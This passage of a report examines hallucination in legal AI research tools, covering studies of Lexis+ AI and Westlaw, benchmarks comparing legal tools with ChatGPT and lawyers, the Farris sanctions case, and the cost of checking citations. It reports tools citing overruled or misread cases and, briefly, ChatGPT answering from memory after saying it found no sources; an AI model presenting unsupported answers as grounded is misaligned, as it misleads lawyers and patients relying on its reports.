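Lexis+ AI's most common problem was poor retrieval. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. Ask Practical Law AI had a similar problem with a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. It retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law, which the tool had to identify as the issue before it could search for the right sources.

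Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but misread them. According to one answer, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' rights in the things they created in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage describes an announcement by Linden, the company being sued. According to another, Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska decision did not mention the Supreme Court case.

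A verifier could have caught the *Bragg* mistake, but it would have helped less with the moral wrong doctrine, because the search had missed the right source.

The tools handled users' mistakes fairly well. One question was based on an outdated deadline for retaliatory dismissal claims under the False Claims Act. Lexis+ AI pointed out the error and cited the section that Congress had amended.

### A judge who never existed

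When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia.

The case is real, but the answer fails the other two tests. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, in a dispute that involved an earlier ruling by a Judge Ellis. The opinion also wasn't notable, since the court never formally published it and only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it.

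Magesh and colleagues suggest that the retriever matched the wording of the question. The order it returned is about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times, and has a plaintiff named William Luther. Wilgarten never wrote an opinion, so there was no right passage to find, and the model should have declined to answer instead of presenting this order.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both of the study's questions about Wilgarten. GPT-4 answered both correctly without any documents, as did Westlaw's tool.

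### An overruled case presented as good law

Another Lexis+ AI answer was about when police may search a car without a warrant. According to the answer, if a driver can't produce identification, officers may search places where the driver might have hidden a wallet. In support, it described *In re Arturo D.*, in which California's Supreme Court upheld such a search, and cited a later case, *People v. Lopez*.

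*Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the answer cited the case that abolished a rule as authority for that rule. Similarity search can easily encourage this mistake, because a court that overturns a rule usually first describes it at length. A passage from that description looks like support for the rule when read without the court's decision.

A hurried reader who used a citator might still have missed the error. The citation was to *Lopez*, so the citator would have shown the status of *Lopez*, not of *Arturo D.* The reader would have had to read *Lopez* itself.

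Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were still in force, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the state's Supreme Court struck the law down. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both treated the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current. All three articles that Ask Practical Law AI cited discuss the decision that ended the test, and one has the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. A tool can therefore retrieve a document that reports a change in the law and still give an answer that ignores the change.

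### Missing citations that may be a warning

Westlaw marks a case with a red flag when it is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues never saw the AI tool cite a red-flagged case in the answers they scored. But several times it stated a rule from an overruled or reversed decision without citing anything for it.

One answer concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing one kind of claim settle related ones too. The tool stated the general rule correctly and cited a source, but then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared in a Missouri appeals court decision listed in the search results below the answer. Missouri's Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point.

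The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations in a second pass, leaving out any case with a red flag. They couldn't inspect the system to confirm this. If they are right, a feature meant to stop lawyers from relying on bad law removed the citations that would have alerted them to it, making the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

Removing red-flagged cases before the model reads them would avoid this problem, but it would also discard valid authority, because a case can lose its authority on one point and remain good law on the rest. Showing the citation with its flag seems better, since the lawyer can then judge which point the later court rejected.

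### Objections to the study

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first round of testing covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. That tool can't search case law, so it would have been unfair to judge Westlaw by it. The company granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers tested AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024. It hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, so the first round had not made Thomson Reuters look worse than it should have.

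LexisNexis responded to the general criticism by narrowing its claim. When it launched a second version of its tool, it said that it did not promise perfection, only that all linked legal citations were "hallucination-free". The link to *Luther v. Locke* would have met that standard. The original tool may not have met it, because one user reported in 2024 that it had cited cases from 2025.

The questions were deliberately difficult and included some trick questions. Magesh and colleagues were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising implied. They accept that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors could measure. The trick questions did not inflate the rates, because excluding the false-premise and factual-recall groups would raise Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate from 17% to 19% and Westlaw's from 33% to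 37%.

The complaint that the scoring was too strict is fairer. The researchers counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained one false remark, even if it was long and otherwise useful. They also counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they acknowledge that it could still give a lawyer a useful starting point. They think even the versions of the tools they tested could be worth using as the first step in research.

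The study's most serious limitation now is its age, because its rates describe products from spring 2024. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study, and LexisNexis has since replaced the version tested. The results are still good evidence about how legal retrieval can fail.

More recent evidence about Westlaw's AI tools is anecdotal. Demir describes an October 2026 federal court order about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from one of these tools without confirming them. One case can't show how often the current tools make mistakes.

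### Newer legal tools against ChatGPT and lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, which benchmarks AI systems, compares newer products, though none from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to three tools built for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers at another US firm answered the same questions using any research tools they liked except generative AI.

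Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. Vals AI dropped one question because it contained an error.

When the products gave a response, the legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources. This suggests that web search was good enough for finding the answer, but that a legal database helped more with finding the right authority to cite. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information.

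One such question asked how many states required hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Colorado was about to drop its requirement when the firm wrote the question, and had dropped it by the time the products answered. ChatGPT correctly identified the two remaining states but cited an article instead of the laws. The legal tools missed at least one of the relevant states, and none mentioned Colorado.

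ChatGPT also scored points in less reassuring ways. On eight questions, it said it couldn't find the right documents but still answered from its own knowledge, which could earn partial credit. On a question about limits on political donations, it didn't try to answer and referred the user to official websites. The evaluators still gave it half a point on average, and Vals AI couldn't explain why.

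### How the lawyers compared

The lawyers scored 69% overall, while the four products scored 74–78%. Part of the difference seems to come from the lawyers' shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. But the lawyers received fewer zeros than the products.

When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations, for example, the lawyers gave the basic definition and one case, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored 80–100%. The lawyers did better on a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. They understood that it was about securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a question about property, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

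Some of the published comparisons are inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost on the rest by an average of 9 points. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the overall scores show a lead of only 5–9 points, so it is safer to rely on the overall scores.

The test also made the task easier for the products by specifying in each question which body of law to search, such as federal cases. But nobody could ask follow-up questions, and the legal tools couldn't use their specialised features. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

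Selection is a bigger concern, because companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw their product before publication. Vendors that had signed up to be tested on legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to take part in this one. A company that expects a poor result has good reason to stay out, so the scores may make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

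### Why an 80% accuracy score doesn't mean 20% hallucinations

Legal AI scored 65% for accuracy in 2024 and about 80% in 2025, but the difference doesn't show that it improved, because the two studies measured different things. Magesh and colleagues gave each answer a single label that covered both its accuracy and its sources. Vals AI gave each answer 0–3 points for accuracy and scored its sources separately. The table applies both sets of rules to the same hypothetical answers.

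| Answer | Vals AI, accuracy points | Magesh and colleagues, label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete, with good citations | 3 | Accurate |
| Correct and complete, with no citations | 3 | Incomplete |
| Correct and complete, citing an irrelevant case | 3 | Hallucinated |
| Right conclusion with a minor factual error | 2 | Hallucinated |
| Correct and well cited, but missing part of the reference answer | 2 | Accurate |
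| Wrong conclusion | 0 | Hallucinated |

Readers can't convert an accuracy score under the Vals AI rules into a hallucination rate under the other rules, or the reverse, without the scores for individual answers. Suppose a tool gives ten answers. Five are correct, complete and well cited, four reach the right conclusion with a minor factual error, and one is wrong. Its accuracy score under the Vals AI rules is (5 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 30, or 77%. Under the other rules, half of its answers count as hallucinated. Another tool could also score 77% but have a far lower hallucination rate if it left out minor details instead of getting them wrong.

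The questions differed too. One set came from law firms' everyday work, and the other included trick questions and questions about recent changes in the law. Showing that the products had improved would require running the same questions on old and new versions and scoring the answers by the same rules. The comparison within the Vals AI study is more informative, because ChatGPT and the legal tools answered the same questions.

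### A benchmark that scores each claim

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) breaks answers into claims, since a score for a whole answer can't show how much of it was wrong or where the error came from. Its 317 questions cover the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) in English and Luxembourg's civil law in French. They imitate questions from members of the public, officials and legal experts. A program generated the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them.

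The researchers built their own RAG systems from standard parts, giving each model ten passages of 600 tokens. Software then compared every claim with the reference answer and with the retrieved passages. These results are for systems that used keyword search:

| Model and language | In the reference answer | Only in the retrieved passages | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 54.3% | 42.9% | 2.9% |
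| Mixtral-8x7B, English | 49.1% | 47.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 45.0% | 50.5% | 4.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, French | 48.2% | 35.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, French | 43.6% | 38.5% | 17.9% |

The benchmark counts only the last column as hallucination. By that definition, GPT-4o's rate was 2.9% of claims, which looks much lower than 17% or 33% of answers, but it excludes the much larger share of claims that followed from the retrieved text and did not match the reference answer. The benchmark classes these claims as incorrect too, though some are probably true statements that the reference answer left out, as with many of the unmatched claims in the Canadian test of retrieval.

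GPT-4o's faithfulness in English was 92.4%, but little more than half of its claims matched the reference answer. Some of the unmatched claims may be harmless detail, but others may apply the wrong provision to the question.

The French results suggest that models make more unsupported claims when retrieval is worse. In English, the retrieved passages contained about 82–83% of the facts in the reference answers. In French, they contained about 65%, and the models made several times as many claims that had no support anywhere. The language and the law also differed, so poor retrieval may not be the only reason.

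Das and colleagues found that the software was weak at recognising contradictions, which are among the most dangerous errors in legal advice. The benchmark also has little to offer on changes in the law. Only 3 of its 317 questions depend on jurisdiction or date, compared with 70 of the 202 in the test of commercial tools. A system could do very well on it and still cite *Lopez* for the rule in *Arturo D.*

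### Invented citations across eight versions of ChatGPT

Many people who write legal documents with AI use an ordinary chatbot instead of a legal research tool. Demir states that newer models are not reducing the problem of invented citations, and cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who also tested AI agents on errors planted in legal briefs. Liu's team gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models released between late 2023 and late 2025, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The team wrote the tasks by working backwards from real court filings that contained AI hallucinations. In one task, the model had to object to a recommendation that a court refuse to waive a woman's filing fees.

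The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o (mid-2024), and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation when the rate is 1.23% (1 − 0.9877¹⁰ = 0.12), and a 49% chance when the rate is 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document than older ones, which raises the chance that a document contains an error.

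Liu and colleagues don't mention a search tool in their account of the experiment, so the models were probably citing from memory. If so, the results don't measure how often ChatGPT invents cases when it searches the web, and they aren't evidence against retrieval.

Citing less famous cases doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Newer models cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which could have raised the error rate, but the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest error rates.

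The experiment shows uneven progress, a narrower finding than Demir's summary suggests. GPT-5.1 was still far more reliable than GPT-3.5. The reversal also looks more decisive when GPT-5.1 is compared with the best earlier model rather than a typical one, because the lowest of several measured rates is probably due partly to luck. The newest model in the experiment is about a year old, so the results can't show whether invented citations have become rarer since.

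The measure also leaves out citations of real cases that don't support the point being made. Demir reports that these appeared in 933 of the 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations listed in a public database in October 2026.

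## When the reader has to do the checking

Automated checkers miss some errors and flag many sound claims, so a person often has to compare an AI answer with its sources. That person may be a lawyer with a research subscription or a patient reading the answer on a phone.

### Checking one citation

Suppose a chatbot tells the patient on lisinopril that a few days of ibuprofen are fine, and links to a hospital's web page. Checking that sentence takes four steps:

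1. Open the source. If the link is dead, the page may never have existed or may simply have moved.
2. Find the passage. The page may be long, and the relevant sentence may refer to "NSAIDs" instead of ibuprofen.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim. If the page allows ibuprofen "for up to three days if kidney function is normal", the chatbot has dropped a condition.
4. Judge whether it applies. The page may be out of date, or its advice may be for people who take no other medicines.

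A lawyer checking a case follows much the same steps, but the fourth also includes working out whether it binds the court in question and looking up the case in a citator.

The first two steps mostly require access and patience, but the other two require knowledge. A patient who doesn't know that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor can read a warning about ACE inhibitors and see no reason to worry.

Even a reader who checks every citation this way may not notice what the answer leaves out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A reader can compare a misquotation with the original, but nothing in the answer points to a binding case that the tool missed, so the reader has to redo the research to find it. One New York judge described AI-generated filings that ignored the appellate decisions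 binding on the court, and considered this a major problem.

### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Suppose a check takes five minutes: half a minute to open the source, one and a half to find the passage, two to judge whether it supports the claim and one to judge whether it applies. An answer with 12 citations then takes an hour to check. The OpenEvidence answers described earlier averaged 33 references, so checking one of average length would take two and three quarter hours.

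Whether the tool still saves time depends on how long the job would take without it:

time saved = W − A − n × c

The tool saves W − A − nc minutes, where W is the time the job takes without the tool, A is the time it takes to get a draft from the tool, n is the number of citations and c is the time to check each one. If a legal memo takes 90 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the tool, and each citation takes 5 minutes to check, a draft with 12 citations saves 90 − 10 − 60 = 20 minutes. With 16 citations the tool saves nothing, and with 20 the job takes 20 minutes longer than it would by hand. Correcting any errors adds more time. Williams cites the "verification-value paradox", an argument that the need to verify often leaves AI with negligible net value for lawyers.

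Checking a few citations at random is quicker but misses a lot, so it works better for rejecting an answer than for approving one. If 2 of the 12 citations are bad and the reader checks 4, there is a 42% chance of missing both and a 9% chance of finding both.

It makes more sense to choose citations by what depends on them. A check is worth its time if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the citation is bad, d is the chance that the reader would notice, and L is the time that an unnoticed error would cost. If p is 10%, d is 80% and a check takes five minutes, it pays off when an error would cost more than about an hour. An error in a court filing can easily cost that much. In the ibuprofen answer, the sentence about taking the two drugs together deserves a check far more than the one about taking ibuprofen with food.

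In practice, a lawyer can't fill in these numbers. According to Williams, studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reader is to catch them. When full checking is too expensive, he notes, a lawyer can turn down the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for parts that are easy to verify. The lawyer can also check everything anyway, or check some of it and accept the risk on the rest.

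### How often readers check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, they recruited 303 people online and asked each to type ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number, and its web address appeared only when the participant held the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search based on the answer, while others saw unrelated addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

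Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations earned no more trust than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This isn't surprising, because a random citation looks the same as a relevant one until the reader hovers over it.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never checked any. Checking meant only moving the mouse to the citation number to see the web address. Participants had to do this before they could open a page, so they can't have read the cited pages for more than about a tenth of the answers.

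Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues attribute this to sceptical people being more likely to check. But seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered trust, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. When participants had checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

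The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how often people believed something false. The participants also had little at stake, and someone deciding whether to take a tablet may check more carefully. Someone reading on a phone can't hover over a citation number with a mouse. Still, the results give reason to doubt that readers will catch bad citations. They also fit the 2023 test of search engines, in which annotators rated the system with the worst citations most useful.

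### Bringing the passage to the reader

If readers rarely open sources, developers can show them the relevant text beside the answer. A quotation saves the reader from searching the source, and highlighting can direct attention to the claims most likely to be wrong.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers check AI summaries against the original testimony. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, and the transcript can run to hundreds of pages. One language model summarises the transcript. Another compares the summary with a list of facts that a model has extracted from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The prototype marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and highlights statements that lack support. Lawyers can click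 on a citation to go straight to the testimony.

In one example, the summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. A hurried reader who searched the transcript for the figure would have found it and might have checked no further.

The list of missing facts could also help readers catch omissions, which are otherwise hard to spot. This is feasible because a transcript is a single, finite document, unlike the law of a whole state. But a model compiles the list, so the prototype won't report any missing fact that the model overlooks.

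Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine transcripts but didn't test it on users, so there is no evidence yet that it helps lawyers find more errors. They cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced the time they spent editing. But people may also edit faster because they have stopped looking for mistakes. A better test would be to plant errors in the summaries and count how many of them lawyers find with and without the highlighting.

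### *United States v. Farris*

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal from Kentucky, shows what can happen when a lawyer doesn't check. John Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial judge applied a sentencing increase because he found that Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking. The Sixth Circuit was reviewing that sentence. Farris's lawyer, Steven Howe, was working under a public programme for defendants who can't afford counsel.

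The judges began to suspect that AI had written Howe's main brief because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They then found problems with three of the brief's citations.

| Source | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the sentencing guidelines | It contained a quoted sentence about who counts as a participant | The quotation was not there |
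| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed an increase on similar facts | The quotation was not there, and the court had upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court cancelled an increase because the defendant had directed nobody | The quotation was not there. The court had cancelled the increase over a counting method, and the defendant had admitted directing others |

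The judges ordered Howe to explain. He replied that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then spent six hours adding to it. He had prepared the reply brief the same way. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had never used it like this for an appeal. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft.

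All three sources exist, so a check for invented cases would have found nothing wrong. Searching each source for the quoted words would have shown that all three quotations were false. This would have taken 15 minutes at five minutes per source, although Howe couldn't have known in advance which three citations to check.

The opinion doesn't establish what went wrong inside CoCounsel, because the judges did not describe what the program had searched or which documents it had retrieved. It may have failed to find the two cases, misread them or relied on its training data instead of retrieved text. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* nevertheless cites *Farris* as an example of hallucination by research tools that use retrieval.

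The judges removed Howe from the case and denied him any pay for the appeal. They sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association and to their chief judge, for possible disciplinary proceedings. They gave him credit for his candour and noted that he appeared to have no earlier misconduct of this kind in a 40-year career, but they rejected the idea that citing real cases excused him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs before the court would decide his appeal.

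### An invented case in an English prosecution

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports an error whose origin is less clear. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, had decided to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist.

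In October 2026, the prosecutor said that her citation of the nonexistent case was a mistake and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers argued that the legal points in her record did not appear in that case either.

The High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The question was whether the principles in the record were correct. The child's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. The judges could set the false citation aside because they had the legal knowledge to assess the principles themselves, but most readers of a chatbot's answer lack that knowledge.

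The judges did not explain how *R v J* got into the record, so their ruling doesn't show that AI invented it. But the CPS had admitted in July to putting AI-hallucinated cases before the same court in an extradition appeal. Those written submissions contained two fake cases, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). The cases were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the judgment.

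### What a count of court cases can't show

Demir and Hicks both cite a public database of such cases that belongs to Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. In October 2026 it listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from that year, according to Demir. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

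*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He doesn't try to track every fake citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases in the United Kingdom and has reached 100, so the two totals measure different things.

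Neither count is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI. That number has probably grown fast. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but if AI-written filings had increased eighteenfold while the cases in the database increased tenfold, the risk per AI-written filing would have fallen by 44%.

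The count also leaves out errors that no court noticed. If AI tools started to invent fewer cases but misuse more real ones, an error that is harder to spot, the count could fall without filings becoming more reliable.

Robert reports that the database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered". He may be right, but he relies partly on referrals and searches to find cases, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise as he finds more.

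The database doesn't show whether retrieval helps, either. Some entries list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Where the tool is ChatGPT, the name alone doesn't show whether it searched for sources. Even in *Farris*, where the court asked detailed questions and identified the product, it's unclear from the opinion whether the product ran a search.

### Free look-up tools and paid citators

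Finding out whether a case exists is the simplest part of the job, and it's free for US cases. Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a tool on CourtListener that takes the reader to the case a citation refers to. If a reader pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation. Software developers can use a related service that checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million citations and flags any it can't find. Readers can also connect CourtListener to several AI assistants, so that the assistant searches real cases.

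These tools miss some genuine cases, and they can't show whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Citation Lookup would have found both *Washington* and *Anthony*, but Howe would still have had to read them to learn what they decided.

Commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. The Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is building a free one and testing it on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. A citator shows whether later courts have overruled a case, so it wouldn't have helped Howe, whose problem was what the cases said.

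Other mistakes can't be found by checking a database. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, which found that when writing briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Catching these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

### The lawyer's duty to verify

US lawyers already have to check the authorities they cite. The Sixth Circuit based this requirement on their duties of competence and candour, which apply whatever tools they use. It also held that Howe or another attorney should have supervised the AI's work, rather than relying on staff to do it.

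The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's ethics rules to generative AI. As Williams explains it, lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". But that testing may not apply to later work, because a tool that summarises short documents well may do badly with long ones, and its maker may change the model without the lawyer noticing.

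Several states are writing more specific rules:

- California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. Its State Bar has also proposed amending the rule on candour towards courts, according to Demir. Lawyers would have to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.
- Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.
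- In New York, judges have been able to adopt a model rule since June 2026. It requires people who use AI to review their filings carefully and make sure that they contain no fabricated material. Courts can impose sanctions on those who don't.

A rule gives lawyers a reason to check AI output, but it doesn't make checking easier or guarantee that they do it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams argues that courts and bar associations have turned to policies, training and signatures because they lack evidence about how often particular tools fail at particular tasks. A signature makes someone responsible for errors but doesn't show that the review was good enough to find them.

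### Readers without the access or training

When a New York judge adopts the model rule, it also applies to people who represent themselves. They must review their filings just as a lawyer must, but without legal training and usually without a research subscription. Many use AI because they have no one else to ask. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

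A person without a lawyer can look up a case on CourtListener and read it for free. They may struggle to tell the court's holding from its account of the losing side's argument, or to know that a ruling from another state doesn't bind their own judge. Without a citator, they may not learn that a later court overruled the case. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

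Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. This doesn't prove that people without lawyers are more careless, because nobody knows how many in each group use AI. AI can help people without lawyers by turning an incoherent filing into a readable one. But Williams notes that some judges have seen these filings become better organised but no better argued.

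Legal aid organisations could check AI output on their clients' behalf, but they have difficulties too. A New York State Bar Association report advises them to measure their tools' error rates themselves. Williams thinks they are the least equipped to do this, and that each organisation will end up repeating the work in a slightly different way. He would prefer shared tests that anyone could consult, and software that lets an organisation run the same tests on its own confidential documents.

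Patients have no duty to verify what a chatbot tells them, but they bear the consequences if it is wrong. They may be able to open a hospital's web page but not the full text of the study behind it. Even with the full text, they may not know whether the people in the study were enough like them for its results to apply.

For the ibuprofen question, calling a pharmacist is probably a better check than reading the sources. The pharmacist can ask about kidney disease and other medicines, which the patient may not have thought to mention to the chatbot.
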